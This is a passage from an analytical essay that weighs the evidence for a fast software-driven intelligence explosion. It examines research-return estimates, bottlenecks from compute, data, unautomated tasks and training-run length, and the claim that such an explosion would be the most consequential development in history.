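The final estimate is close to the starting one only because large corrections happen to cancel. The step from 1.4 to 2.8, for example, assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the workforce. Forethought based this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7 doublings, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 instead of 2 gives a final estimate of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5, so the choice between these two rough guesses is enough to decide whether progress accelerates.

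A more cautious approach would ignore gains in ability and count only how many copies the chips can run. This fits the equation better, since reducing the compute each copy needs directly enlarges the workforce. But existing estimates measure the compute needed to train a model rather than to run it. Forethought reasons that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes running a model two to four times as efficient. This lowers the estimate of *r* for image recognition from 1.4 to about 1, and other ways of reducing the compute needed to run models bring it back to between 1 and 2. An *r* above 1 is still fairly likely on this narrower measure, but the resulting explosion would be in the number of copies, not their ability.

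The evidence therefore suggests that *r* could well be above 1, which is all premise 3 requires for an explosion to be possible. It does not support any particular timetable. Forethought puts the chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation at about 60%, and the newer estimates don't justify much more confidence.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

Every estimate so far assumes that the equation still holds when the workforce becomes enormous. Trammell questions this with the idea of **bounded parallelizability**, a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

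In Trammell's model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for coordinating them. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only ten thousand, adding another million doesn't increase its effective effort until its tools improve.

Because of this limit, a low *r* would be strong evidence against an explosion, but a high *r* would only remove one obstacle. If AI software had improved more slowly than research effort grew, both Trammell's model and the standard one would imply that a loop on fixed chips cannot explode. If software improved faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, while Trammell's leaves the question open.

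A slower explosion is still possible if the tools for coordination lag behind the workforce, as long as those tools improve faster than the technology as a whole. Past data give little evidence of whether they would. Trammell thinks that until now technology has usually been held back more by a shortage of researchers than by a lack of ways to coordinate them, so historical estimates of *r* come from a time when the ceiling rarely mattered. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's work and add that economists have tested these models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

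Trammell shows that no developer could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each of a model's ten trillion adjustable connections had only two possible settings, there would be 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible models, and just storing them would take a structure far larger than the observable universe. Researchers therefore have to choose a few experiments, learn from them and choose again. More chips let them run more experiments side by side, but don't shorten the chain of calculations inside each one.

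The ceiling might still be very high, since copies of a model may be much easier to coordinate than people. AI researchers could also work on better ways to coordinate, although Trammell points out that this is another research problem with the same limits. No one has quantified any of this yet. Trammell's argument is a good reason to distrust the later months of the paper's calculation, when the workforce is hundreds of times its starting size, but a much weaker reason to distrust the first few doublings.

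### An initial jump and a final limit

The 2026 paper's calculation omits an immediate gain from automation and an upper limit on software progress, both of which Forethought's August 2025 speed model includes.

Forethought's scenario begins when AI systems can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Forethought estimates that software progress would immediately become between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Five researchers' survey answers about the same situation implied a tenfold gain, and a simple economic formula gave a 15-fold one. Forethought chose a lower figure to be conservative. It also notes that earlier AI systems might already have made the easiest improvements.

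After the jump, *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*. In its model, each improvement lowers *r* slightly, until it reaches zero when software cannot get any better. Chan and colleagues keep *r* constant in their calculation, although they say in a note that it must eventually fall below 1.

Forethought guesses where the limit lies by comparing AI with people. It estimates that the first fully automated AI researchers would need between 100 and a million times as much computation as a person to learn their skills. Human learning is also far from ideal. A machine-learning expert spends much of life learning things that don't help with the job, such as poetry and history, and nobody lives long enough to read everything relevant. Forethought puts the limit between six and sixteen orders of magnitude above the first such systems.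 It describes this estimate as partly guesswork and one of the largest uncertainties in the model.

Running the model many times with different values gave these results:

| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

A "year of progress" here includes the gains that developers normally get from more compute. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to compute, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. The forecast also assumes that the company never pauses to check whether its systems are safe or legal. Forethought says it does not have much confidence in the specific numbers.

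Almost all of the speed in these results comes from the initial jump, so although they appear to support the paper, they come about in a different way. At Forethought's median values, each doubling of software quality makes progress only about 3.5% faster, compared with 31% in the paper's calculation. *r* falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, when the pace has risen by less than a third.

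That makes premise 3 less essential than it first appears. Forethought's earlier study considers a case where full automation cuts the doubling time of software to one month and *r* is only 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows from the start, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. Proving that *r* was a little below 1 would rule out self-sustaining acceleration, but governments would still have to deal with a year of very rapid progress.

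The size of the initial jump deserves more attention than the paper gives it. With a twofold jump, an *r* of 1.2 would add so little that progress would hardly count as an explosion, whereas a 32-fold jump could make progress extremely fast for months even with a low *r*. There is no historical data on what happens when a company suddenly has 900 times as much research labour, so the estimates rest on surveys, formulas and thought experiments.

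### Naam's case for a weak loop

The day before the paper appeared, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam published *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), which argues against an imminent explosion. According to Naam, the best current data suggest that the loop would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with almost any other technology, but without a sudden leap to superintelligence.

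Diminishing returns are central to this case. Naam argues that keeping up the pace of AI progress already takes exponentially more resources, and that large gains in AI ability bring much smaller gains in research. Better AI may then be needed just to stop progress from slowing. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026), an economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, summarises two further points. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and there was no sign yet of faster progress. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

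The fact that research gets harder does not by itself refute premise 3. Chan and colleagues already assume that ideas get harder to find, with a β of about 1. A field can need ever more research and still have an *r* well above 1, as the history of computer chips shows.

Part of the disagreement is about units. Suppose that an AI system's score on some test rises by ten points every time developers use ten times as much effective compute. Someone who counts points sees steady gains that require rapidly increasing effective compute, while someone who counts doublings of efficiency sees exponential growth. Both are right, but the loop depends on how much more research a system can do when its score rises by ten points. Naam's claim that large gains in ability bring small gains in research is about that relationship, so it is a more serious challenge than the growing compute requirement. If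 the claim is right, *E* grows more slowly than *A*, and the paper's equation overstates the loop even under full automation.

Naam's factor of five to ten also describes a loop in which people still do much of the work. Such a loop is weaker than a fully automated one because improvements in AI speed up only part of the research, and it might strengthen quickly as AI takes over more tasks. However, Chan and colleagues write that the newest systems are "likely approaching" the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and a loop that needed to be five times stronger would not be close to it. The two assessments are hard to reconcile, and the paper gives no number that would help a reader choose between them.

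The claim that progress had not accelerated has held up less well. Five weeks after Naam's essay, METR reported the doubled pace at Anthropic and tentatively credited most of the acceleration to AI. Smith cites this as the main evidence on the other side, but notes that it relies on private data and Anthropic's own measure of AI ability. Progress could also accelerate even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself.

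Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went in a few years from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems, through persistence and an unusual ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. If automated researchers have the same strengths, they may find many easy improvements that people have missed. Estimates of *r* based on human research would then be too pessimistic, at least at first. Mathematics does show that AI can still find a great deal in a field that looks exhausted to people. But these overlooked ideas would produce a burst of progress, and after AI had used them up, the remaining ideas would be harder to find.

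In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that adding more agents and compute to a problem leads to more loss and repetition. It draws on the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. In the growth model, repetition would mean a low λ, and a complexity brake would mean that β rises as software improves. Either could push *r* below 1, but neither argument includes a measurement of how soon that would happen.

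Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his conclusion. If companies reported the spending figures that Chan and colleagues want, economists could estimate *r* from research inside frontier companies instead of from counts of academic papers.

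## Whether computing power, data or slow steps would hold progress back

The paper's 17-month calculation includes only researchers and software. An AI company also needs chips for experiments, data for training, people for the work AI cannot yet do, and time for long training runs to finish. Premise 4 is that none of these needs would stop the acceleration. If one of them strictly limited progress, a workforce of millions would spend most of its time waiting.

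### Chips and researchers

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one helps little without more of the other. A parcel company with ten vans and ten drivers will deliver hardly any more parcels if it hires ninety more drivers without adding vans. Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as when a builder can dig a trench with an excavator or forty people with shovels.

Limited computing power may hold AI research back. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and in a software-driven explosion the stock of chips stays roughly the same. But better researchers might make up for the shortage by choosing their experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early.

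The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the usual measure of how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, σ is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per researcher. A σ above 1 means the two are substitutes, and a σ below 1 means they are complements. If σ is zero, companies keep a fixed ratio of compute to researchers whatever the prices, like one driver per van.

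Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed the companies were keeping their costs down, so their response to changing prices would show how easily they could replace one input with the other.

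They analysed the data in two ways. The first counts the total compute a company uses for research and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, if the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies would use about six times as much of it per researcher. Compute and researchers would be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

The second counts near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training run, and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

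These opposite answers come from the same spending data. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if compute could substitute for labour. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. If the price falls to a tenth while the largest run grows a hundredfold, a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. Measured by the cost of such experiments, companies were spending a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

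The second result assumes that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, because Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how a company divided the two, for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and that the estimate could be "badly wrong". It also means that, once the calculation accounts for training compute, the only thing left to explain is how staff numbers moved with prices, and those numbers include people in product and operations jobs.

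The first result is also weaker than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1 and so slightly on the complements side, although they describe the results of all their checks as similar. They also point out that if the first version were correct, adding training-run size to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

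In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, an explosion depends only on *r*, as in the simpler model without compute. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become *easier* to find as software improves. But in that case a constant number of human researchers could have started one without AI's help, which they find implausible.

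### Why cheaper algorithms may not help

More efficient software could ease a shortage of computing power by letting the same chips run more experiments on models of a fixed ability. It may help less when developers are trying to improve their best model, which is usually their goal.

Suppose a company has a third as much compute for research as for training, as Whitfill and Wu assume. If each test is a thousandth the size of the largest training run, the company can run about 330 tests a year. Its algorithms then become twice as efficient, and it uses the gain to train a stronger model on the same chips. A test at last year's scale now takes half as much compute, but a test at a thousandth of the new model's scale takes as much as before, so the company can still run only about 330 a year. Chan and colleagues concede this in a note, saying that better algorithms reduce the compute needed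 for research and training in the same proportion.

Learning from small tests is therefore enough only if the tests keep shrinking relative to the frontier. In the paper's calculation, software quality doubles nine times on the way to a tenfold pace, which makes the workforce about 500 times larger. If extra researchers added nothing without a proportional increase in near-frontier experiments, the number of useful tests would also have to grow 500-fold on the same chips. Tests that began at 1/1,000 of the size of a full training run would have to shrink to about 1/500,000.

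Nobody knows whether researchers could learn anything useful about a frontier model from experiments that small. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI might find better ways to do it. But a company that relied on tiny tests might reject ideas like the transformer, whose benefits appear mainly in large training runs.

The company could also pause work on improving its best model and use every efficiency gain to run more copies and more experiments. That would give it a larger workforce of the same quality, and it could later use the improved algorithms to train a more capable model. This route avoids the constraint in the arithmetic above only if a larger number of equally good researchers can keep finding improvements.

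### What fixed compute does to *r*

When σ is exactly 1, the case between complements and substitutes, a fixed stock of chips reduces what extra researchers can achieve but never stops progress completely.

Ho and Whitfill estimate the size of the reduction from frontier companies' research spending. They guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of it, and settle on two-thirds. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, researchers account for the remaining third, so *r* has to be divided by three when the workforce grows but the chips stay the same.

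The calculation is correct, and it reverses the result. The central estimates fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. In the paper's growth equation, each doubling of software quality would then take about 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time. Even if compute's share is only 59%, the highest estimate falls to 0.78.

Chan and colleagues explain in a note that *r* is lower when only labour grows than when every input does. But they calculate the 17 months using an average *r* of 1.39, without lowering it for this effect, so the figure is for a case in which compute doesn't hold progress back.

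A threefold cut may be too large. A company's budget shows how much researchers and compute each contribute only if the company can buy as much of both as it wants at the going price. Outstanding researchers are scarce, so a company may spend more on chips because it cannot find more people worth hiring. More excellent AI researchers would then be worth more than wages' current share of the budget suggests. In the adjustments described earlier, Forethought lowered *r* by only a quarter when it assumed that compute for experiments stopped growing. The choice of adjustment matters more than the differences between the original estimates. Forethought's cut would leave the paper's average at 1.04, while Ho and Whitfill's would leave it at 0.46.

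### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, one of the paper's 22 authors, had already answered an earlier form of the compute objection. Critics at Epoch AI had cited a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between workers and equipment. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Davidson uses such figures to calculate the fastest progress that unlimited superhuman researchers could make on today's chips. He assumes that labour and compute start out equally important.

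| σ | Fastest possible pace, compared with today's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

The table shows that complements do not necessarily prevent an explosion. By the same formula, Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 0.89 would allow a pace more than 300 times today's, while their estimate of −0.10, treated as zero, would allow no speed-up.

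Davidson finds a limit below ten implausible and a limit below thirty somewhat implausible. Unlimited researchers could improve every part of the software, design much better experiments and learn more from small ones, while a washing-machine factory has few similar opportunities. He adds that the manufacturing studies typically cover about a twofold change in the ratio of workers to equipment, whereas an explosion would change the ratio of researchers to chips by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

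A comment beneath Davidson's post applies the formula to an increase in compute instead of labour. If the two were as complementary as the critics suggest, the formula would imply that a company with today's staff and a single abacus would become only a few times faster by switching to modern chips. That is absurd, so the formula probably fails over such large ranges. This also weakens Davidson's own use of the formula, since he needs it to hold for a workforce thousands of times larger than today's.

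Davidson's best argument is that AI progress did not slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer such experiments were possible. If progress depended strictly on them, it should have slowed. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers and the total amount of compute were both rising and could have hidden its effect. In a software-driven explosion, total compute would no longer rise.

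Davidson guessed that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. A shortage of compute would then do little to slow progress until the AI workforce contributed about 100,000 times as much labour as people do. Even in this reply to the sceptics, which he described as a quick best guess, he put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at only 10–40%. By an explosion he meant a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year and without more hardware. At the recent pace of software progress, such a gain would take more than six years.

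### Data

Developers have trained models largely on internet text and demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Faster progress would presumably lead to a shortage sooner. Expert demonstrations have a different limit, because people may struggle to demonstrate tasks that no person can do.

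Better algorithms could ease the shortage of training data by learning more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who argue that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, so data need not become a bottleneck. They also cite others who expect a lack of high-quality data to hold AI back.

A developer can also have a model produce its own training data, known as synthetic data. The model might attempt a mathematics problem a thousand times while a program checks the answers, and training then makes the successful methods more likely. The program only has to recognise a correct answer, not solve the problem, so the model can improve beyond the abilities of the people who built it. Models' recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied heavily on this method.

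Much of AI research suits automation because an agent can change a training program, run it on a small model and see within hours whether the model learns faster. Biology is harder to automate. If an AI system proposes a thousand drug molecules, a laboratory has to make them and test them on cells, then test the promising ones on animals and eventually on patients. This can take years, and a trial of a sound idea may still fail because the dose was wrong.

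A shortage of biological data could greatly limit what an intelligence explosion produced, but it would not necessarily stop the feedback loop, which mainly needs AI to get better at AI research. Ord argues that even a system with unlimited effective compute might perform poorly in fields without a clear way to score its answers. An explosion might produce AI that was superb at programming and mathematics but mediocre at planning clinical trials. The lack of clear scoring could also weaken the loop, since parts of AI research, such as choosing a direction, have no quick way to score results.

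Generating synthetic data also uses compute. If a model succeeds at a difficult task only once in 10,000 attempts, the developer has to run about that many to get one useful example. On a fixed stock of chips, those attempts leave less compute for experiments and for running the AI researchers, so solving the data problem this way may worsen the compute shortage.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and ten of those days are work that only people can do. Even if AI does the other 90 days of work instantly, the project still takes ten days, so research is only ten times as fast. If AI does those 90 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, and research is about five times as fast.

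The paper uses a tenfold pace as its example, so leaving 10% of the work unautomated would not necessarily prevent an explosion by its definition, but it would stop progress from accelerating beyond that pace. AI might also learn to do some of the remaining tasks. If it took over half of them, the limit would rise from ten times to twenty, and if it took over half of what was left, to forty. Whether progress kept accelerating would depend on whether developers could automate the last tasks quickly enough to keep raising the limit.

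*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility in a model of several connected research fields. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the drag from diminishing returns.

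In the paper's simulation, based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough.

This is only indirect evidence for a software-driven explosion, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. In the model, better hardware and growing revenue also speed up progress, whereas a software-driven explosion would have to happen with roughly the chips available at the start. Six years is also a long time for an event that is supposed to compress years into months, although most of the acceleration might come near the end. Most importantly, the result describes what could happen if automation is rapid, but does not show that developers will be able to automate the last tasks rapidly.

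*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason for doubt by distinguishing the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it can do per unit of compute. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of an AI, but that does not by itself help with tasks that none of the copies can do. The estimate of millions of AI workers is therefore little help in predicting how soon developers will automate the last tasks.

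Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. With research only partly automated, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers say AI helps them, though it has recently been growing.

On those figures, the loop would have to be about two-thirds stronger to reach the threshold. That is closer to the paper's view that the threshold is near than to Naam's five- to tenfold shortfall. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, so the gap could easily be larger or smaller.

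### Training runs and other slow steps

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. If a company had to train a new model from scratch each time it improved its automated researchers, it could improve them at most four times a year.

In the paper's timetable, the third doubling of software quality already takes less time than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. A model that began training at that point would be several doublings out of date by the time it was ready, and the company would have to rely on older models to do the research in the meantime.

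Chan and colleagues suggest more efficient training as a way around this, since a model would reach a given level of ability sooner, but they say it is unclear how far this can go. A company whose training becomes twice as efficient would have to choose between training the same model in six weeks instead of three months and using the full three months to train a better one. If it always chooses the shorter run, its AI researchers will be available sooner but won't be more capable. Trammell notes that faster-running chips could also shorten experiments, but in a software-driven explosion the company has to use the chips it already has.

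The other way is to keep improving one model through post-training, without repeating the long pre-training stage. Ord's analysis suggests that these gains might not last. Some feedback loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving pre-training takes months, while an agent can redesign its scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools, in seconds. Ord expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Post-training changes more of the system than redesigning a scaffold does, but nobody has shown how many rounds of it can keep improving a single pre-trained model.

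*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that once research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly the self-improvement loop can amplify itself. It adds that improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single company is. If competitors learn from each other's models between training runs, one company's training schedule could therefore make the limit seem stricter than it is.

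### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The usual growth equation treats progress as continuous, as though each small discovery immediately made every AI researcher better. Ord instead models progress as a series of discrete steps. Each step is one cycle of the feedback loop, and Ord calls its length the **generation time**.

Each pass through the loop produces a new generation of AI that is better by a finite amount, so ability can become infinite by a certain date only if there are infinitely many generations before then. This is mathematically possible if generation times shrink quickly enough. For example, if the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are.

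Even if the time each generation of AI takes shrinks towards zero, infinitely many generations may not fit into a finite time. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the first ten take nearly three years and the first hundred more than five. The total grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations would be complete, even if each were billions of times better than the last.

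In practice, training and testing a model will always take some time, so generation times will eventually stop shrinking. Ord concludes that infinite growth is much harder than the economists' equations suggest. This does not rule out an intelligence explosion in the paper's sense, which does not require infinite growth.

Any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a fixed date in the standard equation, but normally stays finite in the staircase version if improvements accelerate and generation times cannot fall to zero.

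For example, suppose every generation takes exactly three months. The first makes software twice as good as it was before, the second four times as good as the first, the third eight times as good as the second, and the fourth sixteen times as good as the third. After a year, software is 1,024 times as good as at the start, an improvement that would take nearly four years at the recent pace. The last six months alone bring more than two and a half years of progress at that pace. This would be an intelligence explosion by the paper's definition, even though no training run got shorter.

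Making each generation a bigger improvement than the last is the hard part, because the company would have to find several doublings' worth of new ideas in three months, with the same chips and with AI researchers that do not improve until the next model is ready. A long generation time therefore makes diminishing returns and the compute shortage harder to overcome, though it does not by itself prevent an explosion.

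Ord thinks a plausible explosion would begin at the steady pace set by human researchers, then accelerate as AI shortened the time needed to develop each new generation. Once that time could fall no further, progress would settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and it would finally level off as AI approached some limit. Ord thinks even a steady pace could be dangerous if it were ten times the human one.

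### The least-tested bottleneck

Of the three possible limits, slow steps have the weakest evidence either way. Whitfill and Wu's results on compute conflict, but they are based on real spending decisions. Researchers have projected the supply of internet text, and Anthropic has begun to measure how many research tasks its AI can lead. For slow steps, Chan and colleagues' evidence is little more than the length of current training runs.

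Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, both for pre-training and for post-training with checkable rewards. The companies already know these dates, so reporting them would take little work. The figures would be more useful if each company also reported how much its models improved at research between one pre-training run and the next. If nearly all the improvement came from new pre-trained models, and those still took three months, the later part of the paper's timetable would be hard to believe. If models kept improving substantially between runs, or the runs shrank to weeks without making the models worse, long training times would be a much weaker reason to expect a slow explosion.

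## Why the authors say it could be the most consequential development in history

Premise 5 is that an intelligence explosion would have enormous effects. Chan and colleagues write that it "could be the most consequential technological development in history", because AI systems might quickly overtake human experts in most fields and greatly speed up technological progress.

### What the claim requires

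For the claim to come true, an intelligence explosion must happen, and its effects must exceed those of farming, the steam engine or nuclear weapons. The authors don't estimate the probability of either. For example, if an explosion had a 50% chance of happening, and then a 30% chance of having effects that large, the combined chance would be 15%.

"Consequential" covers harm as well as benefit, so an intelligence explosion could fit the description by curing most diseases or by ending in catastrophe. The authors first justify the claim by the speed of technological progress. When they repeat it in their conclusion, they point to threats to human control of AI and to the checks that stop anyone from gaining too much power.

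The authors cite only I. J. Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine for this claim. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, quotes the passage people usually cite, in which Good calls such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good meant that the machine would do the inventing from then on. That would set it apart from the steam engine, but Good's point doesn't compare how much each changed the world. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which jefftk takes to mean that Good feared people would otherwise destroy themselves.

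Technology as a whole would speed up only if fast AI progress first produced systems that surpass experts in most fields. Companies and governments would then have to deploy those systems, which would need to be good at the slow, physical parts of research as well as the thinking.

### Mathematics as an early case

Rapid gains in AI software might not make AI an expert in every field. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI became superhuman in only a few fields at first, society would have more time to respond. They add in a note that a system might excel at scientific research but handle physical objects poorly.

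AI reached roughly that stage in mathematics during 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. The model had fully solved 63% of these and special cases of another 27%, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. On 20 November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes frontier AI as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems.

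Few forecasters expected AI to progress this quickly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025.

The effects outside mathematics were much smaller. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects the ideas to lead to practical advances once mathematicians understand them. That will take time unless people let AI understand and apply them too.

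Success in mathematics also has not carried over to every kind of research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their project, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

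How soon AI surpasses experts in "most" fields depends on how many fields have quick, reliable ways to check work. Mathematics and much of programming have them, but diplomacy, management and drug testing mostly don't.

AI has been superhuman in one field for several months, and the world has stayed fairly ordinary. That is a reason to doubt that technology as a whole would speed up quickly. It is less reassuring about the dangers, because results in cybersecurity can also be checked quickly (an attack either works or fails), and an AI system that was superhuman only at hacking could do a great deal of harm.

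### From better AI to faster technology

The effects of the new systems also depend on people using them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. In a rebuttal, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project says Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to delay the use of AI, perhaps for decades. It disputes that prediction and also denies that AI progress faces strict speed limits.

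The delay probably depends on who is using the AI. A developer can use a new model for its own research almost immediately, whereas a hospital has to get approval, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Slow adoption by hospitals would delay cures and widen the gap between the few organisations using the best AI and everyone else, but it would not slow the intelligence explosion.

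Chan and colleagues are unsure whether even superhuman AI would overcome slow experiments, supply chains and regulation. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are far more confident in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

To show how large a change an intelligence explosion would be, the authors imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. People would walk on the moon by mid-1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb would follow the discovery of nuclear fission by about 200 days.

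Their calculation uses the same kind of growth equation as the 2026 paper, but for technology in general, where they assume that extra researchers help less (λ is 0.75) and that ideas get harder to find much faster (β is 2.4). Making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as much research effort, since 21.5<sup>0.75</sup> is about 10. To stay at that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year. Over ten years that comes to:

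21.5 × 1.4<sup>10</sup> ≈ 620

Research effort would therefore have to grow roughly 600-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, which compounds to about ten-million-fold in a decade. By their equation, that is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

The equation counts only the thinking that goes into research, but research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that have to happen one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also argue that the average across all fields is what matters, so rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a complete lack of progress in medicine. To allow for physical limits, they raise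 the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the growth they expect.

The argument about averages supports the calculation more than the conclusion. A century's worth of progress in mathematics without any new medicines would be astonishing, but it would not change most people's lives the way the last hundred years did.

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a harder problem in a footnote, which they credit partly to Philip Trammell. In one version of the equation, extra researchers stop being useful sooner because the remaining work has to wait for earlier results. Ten million times as much effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear. Historical data cannot settle which version is right, because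 no field's number of researchers has ever grown ten-million-fold.

Robots might eventually do the physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a $100,000 robot working almost around the clock could pay for itself in less than six months. But in their example of automated factories that build more automated factories, the number of factories doubles only about every two and a half years. Even with good robots, the physical economy could fall well behind a software explosion that lasted months.

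### Cures and other benefits

Chan and colleagues say an intelligence explosion could bring benefits years or decades sooner than they would arrive at today's pace of AI progress. Their examples are medical cures and a potential technology for manufacturing products with atomic precision on a large scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse add much longer healthy lives, enough wealth to give everyone a billionaire's standard of living, and better tools for governing and cooperating.

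The value of an earlier cure depends on how much of the wait AI can remove. Suppose a disease kills 200,000 people a year, and a drug to cure it would take five years to design and eight to test. If AI cut the design stage to a month, the cure would arrive almost five years sooner and save nearly a million lives. But patients would still wait eight years for the tests, however good AI became at designing drugs.

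Kapoor and colleagues think sceptics who point to clinical trials as the bottleneck often stop too soon. They want to know whether simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators could change their procedures to speed up trials. If such reforms took two years off the tests in the example, they would save another 400,000 lives without any further improvement in AI.

The benefits of an intelligence explosion are smaller than the dangers in one respect, which is how long they last. If a cure arrives in 2035 instead of 2050, people who would have gone without it gain fifteen years of health. That is a huge benefit, but from 2050 people would have had the cure anyway. If people lose control of AI permanently, the damage could continue indefinitely.

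### Losing control of AI systems

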